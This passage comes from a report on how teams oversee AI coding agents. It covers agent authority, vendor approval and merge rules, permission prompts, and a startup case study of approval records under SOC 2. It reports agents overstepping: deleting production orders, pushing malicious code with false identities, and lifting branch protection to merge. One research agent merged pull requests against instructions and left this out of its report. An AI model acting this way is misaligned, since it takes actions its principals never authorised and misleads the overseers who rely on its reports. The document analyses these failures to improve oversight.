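The operator still needed judgement when agents reviewed the work, because someone had to know what each reviewer had looked at and what its verdict could support. The building and reviewing agents also came from the same model family, so they may have shared blind spots. The case covers only failures that somebody eventually noticed, so it can't show how much the controls missed.

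Ferris and Bonilla cite compilers as an encouraging precedent. After FORTRAN began translating programs into machine code in the 1950s, checking each machine instruction by hand became less practical, and over time programmers came to rely on test suites and mathematical proofs about the translation. So people can responsibly use code they have not read. But a compiler translates a program whose meaning is already fixed, whereas an agent has to guess what a vague request means and may edit its own tests. The precedent therefore supports looking for other evidence that the code is correct more than it supports trusting the agent.

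### Accountable partial understanding

Hardly anyone understands the whole of a large system, and the operator is an extreme case. Dykstra (2026) argues in *Accountable partial understanding* that security teams should accept this and focus on making the limits of their understanding explicit. He gives six conditions that partial understanding must meet to count as accountable. They might look like this for the shop's page-count fix.

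| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Bounded scope and stated assumptions | The tests cover 45 orders, and the fix assumes that cancelled orders count |
| Evidence that others can inspect | Test results that anyone can reproduce, beyond the agent's summary |
| Assigned responsibility | The owner of the order pages accepts the remaining uncertainty |
| Visible unknowns | Nobody has tried a multiple of 20 |
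| Ability to act | The owner can run that case, hold back the change or revert it |
| Maintenance over time | The team repeats the checks if the page size changes |

People in different roles need to understand different things about an agent's work. A developer needs to know what changed and which assumptions the change relies on. Whoever runs the servers needs to know what the software is doing now and how to roll it back. An auditor needs to know what the evidence covers and who accepted the work it doesn't cover.

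Dykstra also warns against *self-attestation*, where one agent writes a patch and its tests, summarises the results and declares them sufficient. He recommends that at least some of the evidence come from checks that the agent neither wrote nor can change. Those checks should be more independent when a change could do more damage.

An obvious objection is that a person who cannot evaluate a change cannot answer for it, even if someone has recorded the unknowns. Dykstra accepts much of this. He calls a person a *liability sink* if she is formally part of the process and takes the blame, but cannot understand or challenge what the system does. He also explains how relying on an agent differs from relying on a colleague. If the operator had accepted a backup system on an engineer's word, she could have questioned the engineer, who would have had professional and legal duties. When an agent approves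 something, nobody is responsible unless people have arranged for someone to be.

The objection is right about someone who has only a summary and an approve button, but people can sometimes evaluate a change without reading its code. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* failed when they did not look for the relevant risk, did not produce evidence that would reveal it, or misread that evidence. Somebody without software training can sometimes avoid all three failures. The operator could restore last night's backup to an empty system and look for yesterday's appointments. If they are there, she has better grounds for trusting the backup than a programmer who has read the backup code but never restored a backup.

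For other changes, she has no such test. A flaw that lets one patient see another's notes might appear only under a combination of requests that she would not think to try. She could not tell whether a security test covered it, and if she asked another agent, she could not tell whether its answer was right either. She should then get help from a person who can judge the evidence, or not accept the change. How much she needs to understand therefore depends on how the change could fail and whether she could recognise the failure.

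The six conditions also have a weakness because a record of unknowns, like an agent's list of what it did not check, will be incomplete, as Dykstra says. He suggests testing a team's practice in two ways. One is to see whether people can trace each claim to evidence, assumptions and a responsible person. The other is to change something, such as an outside package, and measure how quickly the team notices which earlier conclusions no longer hold. He presents the proposal as a framework, and there is no evidence yet that teams who follow it accept fewer bad changes.

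### Trusting the submitter instead

A reviewer who can't evaluate a change may go by who submitted it instead. This is common, since a project's record with a particular agent was among the best predictors of which performance fixes it merged. It is also reasonable when the submitter is a known colleague whose past work has been checked.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested AI agents' hacking skills with internet access open and some safety filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent went beyond its task and proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. It used false identities to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

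Signs of trustworthiness that a submitter can produce for itself, such as a plausible profile or apparent support from other users, are weak grounds for accepting code because they could look much the same whether the change was honest or malicious. Reviewers can assess the change itself, including what the code does and whether the project needs it, without having to believe the submitter.

This was one refusal under deliberately permissive conditions, so it does not show how often maintainers would catch such an attempt. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and the experiments on silent defects give little reason to count on that vigilance. But a maintainer can decline a stranger's code simply because she can't work out what it does, without having to prove that it is malicious.

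## What an agent may propose, approve, merge or change

A maintainer's refusal keeps code out only if the agent cannot merge without her approval. That depends on the agent's *authority*, which covers both what it is allowed to do and what it is technically able to do. People often treat four questions about authority as one, but the answers differ for the agent that deleted real orders while repairing the shop's delivery charge. The last question concerns the agent's *principal*, the person it acts for.

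| Question | Answer for the deleted orders |
|---|---|
| What can the agent do? | It has a command line, so it can send a delete command to any database it can reach |
| What do its credentials allow? | The production password lets whoever holds it delete orders |
| What did its principal tell it to do? | Correct the delivery charge |
| What did its principal have the right to delegate? | Edits to the checkout code, but not the deletion of customers' orders |

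The database checks only the password, so it will delete the orders even though nobody asked for the deletion and the developer had no right to ask for it.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports milder cases described by software practitioners. One practitioner gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change a single project. The agent also changed other projects, which went beyond the task even though its permissions allowed it.

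Problems also arise when an agent has more access than the person instructing it. If a trainee who can't open the production database gets a shared agent to open it for her, she gains access that nobody granted her. GitHub limits this risk for its cloud agent, which works in the background, by accepting tasks only from people with write access to the repository. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) reports this rule in a comparison of four coding agents' documentation.

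### From reading to changing the gate

An agent's powers can be ranked roughly by how far they take its work towards the shop's customers.

| Power | What the shop's agent could do with it | What could still prevent harm |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Study the order pages, or find a password | Limits on where it can send what it has read |
| Propose | Open a pull request with the page-count fix | Checks, approval, merge and deployment |
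| Run commands | Run the tests, or delete orders | Its credentials and any isolation from other systems |
| Approve | Supply the one approval that the main branch requires | Checks and the merge |
| Merge | Put the fix into the main branch | Deployment, if it is a separate step |
| Deploy | Put the fix in front of customers | Monitoring and rollback |
| Change the gate | Lower the number of required approvals to zero | Whatever protects the rules themselves |

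The order is only approximate because running a command can be harmless or do more damage than a bad merge, depending on the agent's credentials. Reading is also riskier than it looks because a file may contain a secret, or text that someone planted to give the agent new instructions, an attack known as *prompt injection*.

Changing the gate is a different kind of power from approving or merging particular changes under rules that somebody else set, because it determines which rules apply to every later change, including the agent's own. If the shop's agent can both merge and edit the approval setting, it can set the number of required approvals to zero and merge the faulty page-count fix. An auditor who checks only whether each merge met the requirements in force at the time will find nothing wrong.

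An agent may get this power without anyone meaning to grant it. Some rules are stored in the repository, in files such as CODEOWNERS or the test scripts, so an agent that can only propose changes can still propose weakening those rules. Cursor, a code editor with its own agents, has a partial safeguard. According to Farrag and Saber, if a pull request edits Cursor's approval policy, Cursor applies the policy already on the base branch, or requires a person's review if there is none. This prevents the pull request from loosening the rule it has to pass, but a person can still approve the looser rule for later changes without noticing what it does.

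Teams may also exempt an agent from a rule that would block its work. A rule that allows only certain authors to commit to a repository can block GitHub's cloud agent, and GitHub's documentation suggests adding the agent to the list of accounts that may bypass the rule. Cursor's merge queue similarly needs permission to bypass the repository's merge restrictions.

Switching on a product can change the rules for reviewing code. From 20 July 2026, enabling GitHub's Code Quality feature also created a rule that automatically requested a Copilot review of each pull request. GitHub (2026) reversed this on 7 August after users said that adding a reviewer should be their choice. The rule probably did little harm because it added a review, but a team that doesn't check its settings could just as easily miss a change that removes one.

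### What vendors let their agents approve and merge

The rules differ between vendors, and some are only weeks old. All the rules below, except the one for Copilot code review, come from the documentation that Farrag and Saber collected for a study first published in August 2026 and revised in September.

| Tool | Rule on approving and merging | Date |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's cloud agent | May not approve or merge its own pull request, and the requester's approval does not count | August–September 2026 |
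| GitHub's Copilot code review | May give an approval that counts, if the team turns this on | 1 September 2026 |
| Cursor | May approve a pull request below a risk level that the team sets | August–September 2026 |
| Claude Code | In auto mode, needs a person's permission to approve its own pull request or to merge one that no person has approved | August–September 2026 |
| Devin | Documentation recommends human review but offers merging and automatic merging | August–September 2026 |

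The restriction on the requester prevents a developer from asking the cloud agent for a change, then approving and merging it without anyone else seeing it. The agent opens pull requests from its own account, so the developer would otherwise count as an independent reviewer. GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot* already stated the restriction in 2025, when the agent was in preview. The restriction has an effect only if the repository requires approvals, in which case someone other than the requester must approve the change. A developer who works alone would have to switch off the approval requirement or bypass it.

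GitHub does not let the agent merge its own work on its own initiative, but a person can apparently instruct an agent session to merge a pull request. Farrag and Saber found a page, read on 10 September 2026, about an "agent merge" option in the Copilot app. A user can tell a Copilot session to fix whatever is blocking a pull request and merge it as soon as the repository's rules allow.

The larger change is that Copilot can now submit approvals that count towards the number required for merging. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), a team has to turn this on in a separate setting, which is off by default. Every Copilot review now also assesses whether the pull request is ready to approve, but that assessment alone doesn't count towards merging. New commits cancel Copilot's approval, as they would a human's. The feature is in public preview.

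Five days earlier, GitHub (2026) had announced that Copilot could also automatically review pull requests opened by bots, including its cloud agent. A team that uses both features should check whether Copilot's approval counts on the cloud agent's pull requests. If it does, the requester could merge a change that one GitHub agent wrote and another approved, without a second person looking at it. That would undo much of the protection that the restriction on requesters provides, and it would fail SLSA's two-human rule.

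This is in tension with GitHub's 2025 post *Code review in the age of AI*, subtitled "Why developers will always own the merge button". The two don't strictly contradict each other, because approving is not merging. But the post also attributed the pull request's success to a merge button that stayed inactive until another developer had approved the change. Copilot can now give that approval, so a developer can merge a change that nobody else has judged.

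Cursor's product goes further than older merge bots, which apply fixed rules and don't assess the code itself. For instance, an older bot might merge a minor update to an outside package if the tests pass. Cursor's product estimates the risk of each change, using the team's policies and the findings of other AI reviewers. It approves the change if the risk is below the team's limit and no reviewer has reported a problem that needs a person. According to Cursor's documentation, this doesn't replace a full code review. However, Farrag and Saber checked 32 Cursor pages and found no general requirement for a person to approve an agent's changes before the merge.

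In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model checks the agent's actions and, by default, blocks attempts to disable automated checks or deploy to production. A person can manually allow a blocked action. Auto mode is the default on several subscription plans, but not for Enterprise customers or unattended runs. Outside auto mode, reviewing changes before merging is only a recommendation in the documentation. Devin's strictest rule is that the user must explicitly approve each deployment through its hosting feature.

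Most of these controls are optional. Farrag and Saber identified 15 mechanisms across the four tools and GitHub's own settings that hold work back until a check occurs. Someone can switch off, leave off or bypass 13 of them. The vendors state the default for only six of the 15, so a team can't assume that a documented control is active in its own repository. The study covers vendors' documentation, so it can't show how teams configure these tools.

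### Who merged and who decided

Agents rarely merged changes in 2025, at least under their own names. In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) traced 29,585 pull requests from the AIDev dataset until they were merged or closed. They classified the account that made the first commit and the account that merged the request as human or automated. Agents made the first commit in at least 96% of the requests from Cursor, Devin and Copilot. But across all five tools in the study, automated accounts made only 54 of the merges, or 0.24%.

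Even these 54 merges don't show that an agent decided anything. In 33 of them, a person had completed a review before an automated account merged the change. That person probably made the decision, and the automation carried it out, much as the merge queue does for the shop.

The other 21 merges had no recorded review. An administrator may have set GitHub to merge any change that passes its tests, somebody may have waived the usual rules once, or an agent may have decided by itself to accept the change. These cases look the same in the log, which records the account that executed the merge but not who chose to accept the change. Telling them apart would require the repository's merge settings and protection rules, and GitHub shows the protection rules only to people with administrative access.

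Chung and Hassan treat the 21 merges, 0.07% of all the pull requests, as the most an agent could have decided alone. This limit covers only merges by accounts they could recognise as automated, because an agent using a developer's account would count as human. The other 99.76% of merges, made from human accounts, are also ambiguous, since the account's owner may have carried out somebody else's decision.

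Over 90% of the pull requests date from the second and third quarters of 2025. That was about a year before Copilot's approvals could count, so the small number of automated merges may not reflect current practice.

### How developers answer permission requests

Rules on approving and merging cover what is in the pull request, but not effects outside the diff, such as the deleted orders. Opening a pull request can also have such effects, because continuous integration runs the agent's code. By default, GitHub doesn't start these runs for its cloud agent until someone with write access clicks a button to allow them. Farrag and Saber point out that this person can click the button without reading anything.

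For many other actions, the main control is a *permission request*, where the agent pauses and asks whether it may continue. Two studies from the summer of 2026 looked at how people respond to these requests. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Wu and colleagues asked their 203 developers how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review.

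In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% of respondents said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee called reading every request "exhausting", and another said that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

When Salerno and colleagues asked what respondents would never grant, 62% named access to sensitive data and 56% named full administrative control of the machine. Nearly all (98%) were more willing to allow an action that only reads. These attitudes can conflict, since an agent can get sensitive data by reading it. In the other survey, 21% of developers often approved requests to read secrets or other sensitive files without close review. The samples differ, so this doesn't prove that people break their own rules. But someone who would never knowingly share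 a password can still share one by approving a request without checking which file it names.

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% of respondents often approved at least one type of action without close review. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make people more careful. The figure was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, compared with 43% among the others. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Perhaps the better-informed developers instead watch the agent's output and interrupt the agent, but the researchers didn't test this.

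Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review. Those who inspected diffs were less likely to do so for four of the seven action types, including destructive commands.

These figures don't measure how many approvals were mistakes, because they are self-reported and because approving a familiar, low-risk command without much thought can be sensible.

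Refusing a request can be ambiguous too. Someone Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests while debugging. The agent then stopped asking and tried another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it respected the refusals. If the shop's developer refuses to let an agent open the file with the production password, she may mean "don't open this file" or "don't do anything that needs the production database". She can't show which she means with a single "deny" button, and the agent might look for the password elsewhere. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend separate ways to reject one action and to rule out a whole approach.

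### Previews and rollback instead of more prompts

If people miss dangerous requests, asking them more often will probably not help much. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Participants had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. Rules that people wrote in advance blocked fewer of these actions than case-by-case approval or automated review by a model.

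Wu and colleagues recommend giving people better information about fewer decisions. Low-risk actions could go ahead automatically, while a risky one would come with a *preview* of what it will change. In the shop, the developer learns almost nothing from a request to "run cleanup.sh". A preview might show that the script will delete 212 orders from the production database and that the last backup is nine hours old, so she could recognise the problem at a glance.

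The age of the backup matters because people are more willing to allow actions they can undo. Salerno and colleagues suggest that each request state whether the action is reversible, and that agents ask for extra confirmation only when it isn't. *Rollback*, which restores an earlier state, also helps when nobody noticed the danger in time.

However, rollback can't undo everything. Restoring the nine-hour-old backup would bring back the deleted orders but could lose any that customers had placed since the backup was made. It wouldn't retrieve a password the agent had sent to an outside service or unsend an email to a customer. To prevent those actions, the team has to limit the agent's access beforehand. Checkpoints also take storage and work to maintain, and somebody has to test that they can be restored.

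Many developers seem to want this combination. Wu and colleagues analysed 175 answers to a question about what would make people give agents more autonomy. Two thirds asked for more reliable work, and 59% asked for at least one of firmer limits, a clearer view of what the agent does, and a way to undo it.

Nobody has yet shown that previews improve decisions about coding agents. Wu and colleagues list this as a hypothesis to test and note that previews might only make people more confident. Poor explanations had that effect on the programmers who judged generated assertions. A preview can also be wrong, especially if the agent writes it, so it would be safer to have the database count the affected orders.

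### What it costs to limit an agent's authority

A team can start by giving each agent a separate identity, with its own account and credentials. The platform can then identify the agent as the author and stop it from approving its own work. The team can also withdraw the agent's access without locking out a developer. But the team has more accounts to manage, and it may need another reviewer under rules such as GitHub's restriction on requesters.

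The principle of *least privilege* is to give an agent only the access that its task needs. For the page-count fix, the agent needs to read and edit the code for the order pages and run the tests. It doesn't need the production password. Limiting access this way protects the orders even if the agent misunderstands the task and nobody reads its requests. But it is hard to predict what a task will need. If the limits are too tight, the agent either stops or asks for more access, and frequent requests wear people out.

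Limits work better if software enforces them outside the agent's conversation. An instruction such as "Do not touch production" is only text to a model, and Claude Code's documentation warns that the tool may lose such an instruction when it shortens a long conversation. In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) kept separate permissions for each agent outside the conversation. This reduced the number of successful prompt injections in 75 runs from between 33 and 47 to three. The agents still completed 68 of 75 repairs, compared with 68 to 72 under looser rules.

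Even with fixed limits, an agent may need closer supervision on some tasks than on others. At present, its autonomy seems to depend more on who is using it than on the task. In Wu and colleagues' data, differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in autonomy ratings, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained only 2%. Two developers at the shop could therefore give the same agent very different freedom on the same billing code. Wu and colleagues suggest that teams agree on permissions together.

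Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026), in *Hedwig*, describe a coding agent that adjusts how often it stops to ask. In their survey of 21 experienced users, 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones. Hedwig first applies *hard constraints*, such as a ban on editing production settings, which software enforces whatever action the model proposes. A small statistical model then scores each remaining action, based partly on the size of the change, how much else it could affect and how the developer answered similar requests. Depending on the score, Hedwig carries out the action, carries it out and flags it for later inspection, or stops to ask. Hedwig becomes less likely to ask about a file after the developer approves several edits to it, and more likely to ask after several refusals.

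Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small tasks with 11 write operations in total. They invented histories for a cautious developer and a permissive one. A language model judged which operations needed a check-in. They also ran Claude Code with the same preferences in its instruction file.

| Developer | Check-ins needed | Hedwig | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | 6, including all 4 needed | 2, both needed |
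| Permissive | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Hedwig missed nothing but interrupted more often, including four times for a developer who wanted no interruptions. The test illustrates the trade-off, but it included only two tasks and no real developers, so it can't show which system people would work with more safely.

Learning from approvals is also a problem because, as Salerno and colleagues warn, repeated approval may reflect fatigue or time pressure instead of a preference. If a tired developer clicks "allow" five times, a system like Hedwig could stop asking for approval. Hedwig also uses how carefully the developer reviews changes, which may help. As with merged changes, later checks of the results would be a better basis for deciding when to ask than a count of approvals.

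An agent that lowers its own threshold for asking would be changing the check on its own work. To avoid giving the model this power, Hedwig hides the scores and learned weights from it. The developer can inspect the resulting preferences and revoke any one of them without losing the rest.

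## What an approval record proves

Months after a merge, someone who never saw the work may have to judge it from the records. Suppose a bank that handles the online shop's payments wants proof that no employee can change the payment code alone. The shop hires an auditor, who looks through its merged pull requests and probably reasons like this:

1. Each change has an approval from an account other than the author's.
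2. An account stands for a person.
3. So a second person examined each change.

GitHub's records can confirm the first statement if the approval covers the code that reached the main branch. The second was a fairly safe assumption when only people used people's accounts. Even if both are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a person can approve a change without looking at it. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) tested this reasoning on Bashi AI, a London startup where he is the technical lead.

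### Change control under SOC 2

Bashi AI's software helps credit funds analyse borrowers' confidential financial documents. Prospective clents asked how the company protects those documents, so it began preparing for a SOC 2 audit. In this type of audit, an outside accountant evaluates a service company's controls against criteria published by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and reports on them for the company's customers.

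According to G5 Cybersecurity's *COSO*, the criterion for changes, CC8.1, requires a company to authorise, document, test, approve and implement changes to its software, among other steps. The criterion doesn't mention a second person. The institute's more detailed "points of focus" go further, and Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* stresses that nobody should be able to approve or test their own work. But a company doesn't have to meet every point of focus, as EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) explains. It has some freedom to choose its controls and the evidence for them. *SOC 2 Academy*, from the audit firm KirkpatrickPrice, advises companies to keep a database of every change, who authorised it and who implemented it.

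Bashi AI chose approvals from a second account as its evidence. A change could enter the main branch, or a release could enter production, only through a pull request that someone other than its author had approved and that had passed a required check.

### Three people and many agents

Manji and two engineers made up the team, and all three used Claude Code. Manji ran many sessions in parallel. One session coordinated the work and ran the merges, another reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals, and others wrote code. No agent had its own GitHub account. Manji's sessions used his login, which could open, approve and merge pull requests and change the branch protection.

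The study covers all 786 pull requests that the team merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. A bot that updates outside packages opened 63 of them, and the main results leave these out. Agents had a part in about 657. Of these, 229 carried an explicit marker, such as a note naming an agent as co-author. Manji inferred that agents had a part in the other 428 because they came from his account, where agent sessions opened nearly all the pull requests.

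He then compared GitHub's records with the saved transcripts of his agent sessions, which went back to 14 September. Whenever a transcript contained a command to approve or merge, he looked for the matching event on GitHub. He checked 30 of these matches by hand and found one error.

### The core gate property

For each merge, Manji calculated what he calls the *core gate property*. A merge has this property if GitHub's records show two things:

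- An account other than the author's approved the pull request's final revision before the merge.
- The required check started and passed on that same revision before the merge.

A dismissed approval doesn't count. If a reviewer submitted several reviews, or the check ran several times, only the latest review or run before the merge counts.

Suppose the shop merges its page-count fix at 12:00. A colleague approved the final revision at 11:40, and it passed the check at 11:50, so the merge has the property. The table changes one detail at a time.

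| Change to the timeline | Does the merge still have the property? |
|---|---|
| The colleague approved an earlier revision | No |
| The colleague requests changes at 11:55 | No, because her latest review is no longer an approval |
| Someone reruns the check at 11:52, and it fails at 11:58 | No, because the latest run failed |
| The check starts at 11:58 and passes at 12:05 | No, because it finished after the merge |
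| The colleague's agent submits the approval through her account | Yes |

Branch protection should enforce both conditions, but calculating them again can find merges that happened while the protection was off, merges into branches it didn't cover, and merges where a tool misread the check. The calculation took about a thousand read-only requests to GitHub for the whole study, so a team could easily run it every week.

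| Period | Merges | Approval of the final revision | Passed check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September | 391 | 105 | 379 | 103 (26%) |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 | 55 | 41 (69%) |
| Enforced, from 3 October | 273 | 267 | 267 | 267 (98%) |

In the setup period, the missing evidence was nearly always the approval. Another account's approval was missing before 264 of the merges, and in 22 more it covered an earlier revision. These merges broke no rule, because the team had not yet adopted the control. In the enforced period, the six merges without the property went into working branches, which the rule deliberately excluded. All 263 merges into the main branch had the property.

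The rise from 26% to 98% shows that approvals and checks now came before the merge and applied to the right revision. Agents submitted some of the approvals, so the rise does not show that people examined more of the changes.

### Seventy-one approvals with an unknown decider

Of the 263 merges into the main branch, 192 had a valid approval from an engineer's account. The other 71 (27%) had only an approval from Manji's account, submitted in each case by an agent session. In 57 of the 71, the engineer's pull request also had agent markers, so one agent had helped write the change and another had submitted the approval. On GitHub, it looked as if one person had checked another's work.

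Manji decided on some of the 71 changes himself and told a session to submit the approval. He left others to sessions that he had instructed to review the code critically. He kept no record of which were which, and GitHub shows the same approval either way, so an approval is no evidence of who decided (a strength of 1). From the approvals alone, the number he decided on personally could be anything from none to all 71.

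The transcripts help with some of the five steps of acceptance but not with the decision.

| Step | What the evidence establishes | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the change | Whether a session opened the pull request | How much of the code an agent wrote |
| Reviewing it | A session's own review | What any person read |
| Deciding to accept it | Nothing | Whether Manji or a session decided |
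| Submitting the approval | The account and the session | – |
| Executing the merge | The account, and usually the session or script | On whose instruction |

The other 192 merges have not been verified as human decisions either. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers, and at least one engineer used review agents. GitHub's records alone don't show how many of the 263 changes a second person decided to accept, so the number could be anywhere from 0 to 263. The engineers' own accounts make it plausible that the number is at least 192.

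Researchers can also misread records like these. When Chung and Hassan studied who merges agents' pull requests, they counted an account as automated if GitHub labelled it a bot or its name contained a word such as "copilot" or "claude". They would probably have counted Manji's account as human. From 28 September, it made 317 merges, and he could trace 310 of them to an agent session or a script that agents used.

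By 16 October, 43 of the 71 changes had reached production. Manji expects an auditor to look there and to assume that Manji gave the approvals himself. He therefore proposes that companies disclose agent-submitted approvals in the system description that accompanies a SOC 2 report, and keep a record showing that a person with authority made each decision. His proposal fits the revised guidance, which EY says emphasises giving readers enough detail to understand a company's systems and controls.

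The 27% comes from one startup over two weeks, so it is no guide to other teams. No auditor has assessed the evidence, and outsiders can't check the transcripts because they are confidential. Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to record, and analyzed the evidence and wrote the paper with Claude's help. But much of what he reports reflects badly on his own controls, which makes it more believable. One case is also enough to show that an approval can satisfy every rule even when nobody can establish who decided to give it.

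### Suspended rules and misread checks

Agents used Manji's login both to approve pull requests and to change the approval rules. On 25 September, one session extended the approval rule to administrators. About an hour later, another session lifted it, and that session and its helpers merged nine pull requests before restoring the rule. On 29 September, a script lowered the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request, and restored the setting ten seconds later. Starting the next day, during an emergency security repair, scripts repeatedly suspended the rule for administrators, merged a change, and restored the rule.

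An auditor who opened the settings page after any of these merges would have found the rule in force. The company's GitHub plan didn't include access to the audit log through the API, so Manji had to reconstruct the changes from transcripts and from a change log that agents had helped to write. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, a working draft, lists the same sequence as an attack, in which an administrator removes a rule, pushes a change, and restores the rule to hide what they did. Nothing suggests bad intent at Bashi AI, but the settings would look the same after an attack.

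An emergency can justify an exception. Linford & Company's *Emergency Changes*, also from an audit firm, recommends defining emergencies in advance, having a designated person approve each emergency change, and documenting it. In the transition period, 17 merges into the main branch or production lacked the core gate property. Thirteen received approval afterwards, and four never did. Manji treats late approval under a recorded emergency procedure as a different audit finding from no approval.

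The change log wrongly recorded that four pull requests merged on 1 October had passed the required check. Three had failed it, and the fourth had no run that started before the merge. After a failed job was rerun, the merge script had read a summary of the checks instead of the required check itself. GitHub would normally have blocked the merges, but its enforcement was off. The failing test depended on the date and was also failing on the main branch, so these changes may not have caused the failure.

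### Approvals of earlier revisions

An approval supports only the revision that the reviewer saw. GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) announced two changes that tightened this link. An approval would count only towards the pull request where the reviewer gave it. Under the setting that dismisses outdated reviews, GitHub would also cancel approvals if the merge base changed after the review. The merge base is the last commit that the branch and its target have in common.

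On Bashi AI's protected branches, this mostly worked. From 28 September, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals across 84 pull requests because their final revision had changed. All but one of these pull requests got a new approval before the merge. The exception was a production release, which a reviewer approved five hours after the merge. Only 26 of the dismissals followed new commits on top of the approved work. The others came from updating a branch with the latest main branch or rewriting its history. Reviewers therefore often had to approve again when little or nothing in the diff had changed, and one engineer said these approvals took "close to zero effort".

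On unprotected branches, approvals stayed in place when the code changed. On 14 October, agents had divided a redesign into a *stack* of eight pull requests, each building on the one below. An engineer had approved all eight. An agent then merged the upper seven in 58 seconds, working from the top and merging each into the one below. Each merge added code to the next pull request, so six of the approvals no longer covered all the code that the agent was merging. The checks on those six pull requests started eight to eleven minutes after the merges, and all passed.

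This broke none of the team's rules. The combined change, with 1,325 changed lines in 56 files, still needed a new approval and a passing check to enter the main branch, and it got both. Checking only the combined change can be a sensible design. But anyone counting approvals would include six that did not apply to the merged code, and GitHub attributes all seven merges to Manji. The final approval also doesn't show whether the engineer read the combined change as closely as its parts.

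### What a person's approval covers

The third step of the auditor's reasoning can fail even when a person definitely gave the approval. Manji asked both engineers how they reviewed. On a five-point scale for whether they had read and understood every changed line, one answered 3 and the other 4. The first engineer had agents read the diff, run the tests and draft the review, then checked their findings and decided whether to approve. A person made that decision, but it depended on what the agents found, so a fault they all missed could easily get through.

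Both engineers thought their reviews helped most when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data or boundary values. In one case, an engineer ran a test five times and it failed three times, although continuous integration had passed. The team fixed the problem before merging. On GitHub, a quick approval of an unchanged diff would look the same as an approval that followed this kind of testing. Only two engineers answered, and their manager asked the questions, so their answers illustrate how reviewers work but don't show how common these practices are.

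An approval also may not enforce the conditions a reviewer attaches to it. On 16 October, the first engineer approved two pull requests on the condition that a figure be fixed, because it would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub counts an approval in full regardless of the accompanying comment, and both pull requests were soon merged into the main branch without the fix. The engineer should have requested changes instead, because the gate could then have blocked the merge.

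### What SLSA and in-toto attest

A customer may want evidence they can check without access to the shop's repository. Software supply-chain frameworks offer *attestations*, which are signed statements about how software was made. Under SLSA's source rules, the hosting platform creates an attestation when a branch changes, recording who changed it, when, and which rules the platform enforced.

This would help with the suspended rules at Bashi AI. SLSA requires a team to show that a control has applied continuously since a starting revision. Any change that enters while the control is off resets that starting point, even if someone restores the control ten seconds later. A customer would then see that the team claims continuous protection only since the last interruption.

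It helps less with the second step. SLSA's two-human rule should exclude an approval that an agent decided to give, but the platform can identify only accounts. An early version of SLSA made the software's producer responsible for matching accounts to trusted people. Under the current draft on threats, producers should make sure that nobody controls several accounts with review rights, and should track reviewers who can also control a privileged bot. In both versions, the producer has to link accounts to people, and the attestation will be wrong if that link is wrong.

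SLSA does not cover the third step. The draft lists a reviewer who approves a change without looking at it as a threat that SLSA doesn't currently address. SLSA's earlier page, *Source integrity threats*, explains that two trusted people serve as a proxy for the software producer's intent. Two approvals are reasonable evidence that a change does not serve one person's hidden purpose, but much weaker evidence that the code is correct.

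in-toto is a more general framework, which Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues (2019), in *in-toto*, introduced. A project's owners sign a *layout*, which lists the steps in producing the software and who may perform each one. Whoever performs a step signs an attestation, and a verifier compares the attestations with the layout. A guest post for SLSA (2023) by in-toto's maintainers includes a sample attestation for a human review. It identifies the commit, gives the result as "PASSED", links to the review and records the time. It has no field for what the reviewer read or who made the decision.

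The signature on such an attestation shows which key was used, but not who or what used it. If the shop's layout accepts reviews signed with the code owner's key and her agent can use that key, the agent's review will pass verification, just as the approvals through Manji's account passed GitHub's rule.

This evidence also has no common format. SLSA leaves the format of its detailed source attestations to each platform. According to autogov's *predicate* (2026), the documentation for a tool that produces attestations, neither SLSA nor in-toto has a standard format for source reviews, so autogov defines its own. In that format, the tool reports continuous protection only if it can read the history of the rules. The same condition would be useful at Bashi AI, where nobody could retrieve the earlier settings from GitHub.

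Other tools try to make the record harder to alter. An in-toto attestation can identify the commit a program was built from without showing whether that commit was ever the legitimate latest version of its branch. *gittuf a signed log for git refs* (2026) describes a tool that records this information in a signed log, which clients can check with keys kept outside the hosting platform. The project also has a GitHub app that records approvals as attestations. This protects against someone falsifying the history later, but if an agent approved a change through a person's account, the log would record it as that person's approval.

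### Remedies, tried and untried

When agents overstepped, Bashi AI at first responded mostly by writing more instructions. On 19 August, Manji started a research agent and told it to report back without taking any action. Instead, it merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third. The agent's report left this out, and Manji learned of it from a routine query. Between 21 September and 8 October, the team wrote 45 standing corrections for later sessions to read. Technical mechanisms fully enforced three and partly enforced seven, while the other 35 were only text. Manji classified the corrections with a model's help and without a second rater, so the counts are approximate, but text-only corrections clearly outnumbered those with any enforcement.

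By 19 October, the team had put few of the proposed remedies into practice.

| Problem | Proposed remedy | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Agents approve through people's accounts | Separate agent accounts, and approvals that count only from people | Planned |
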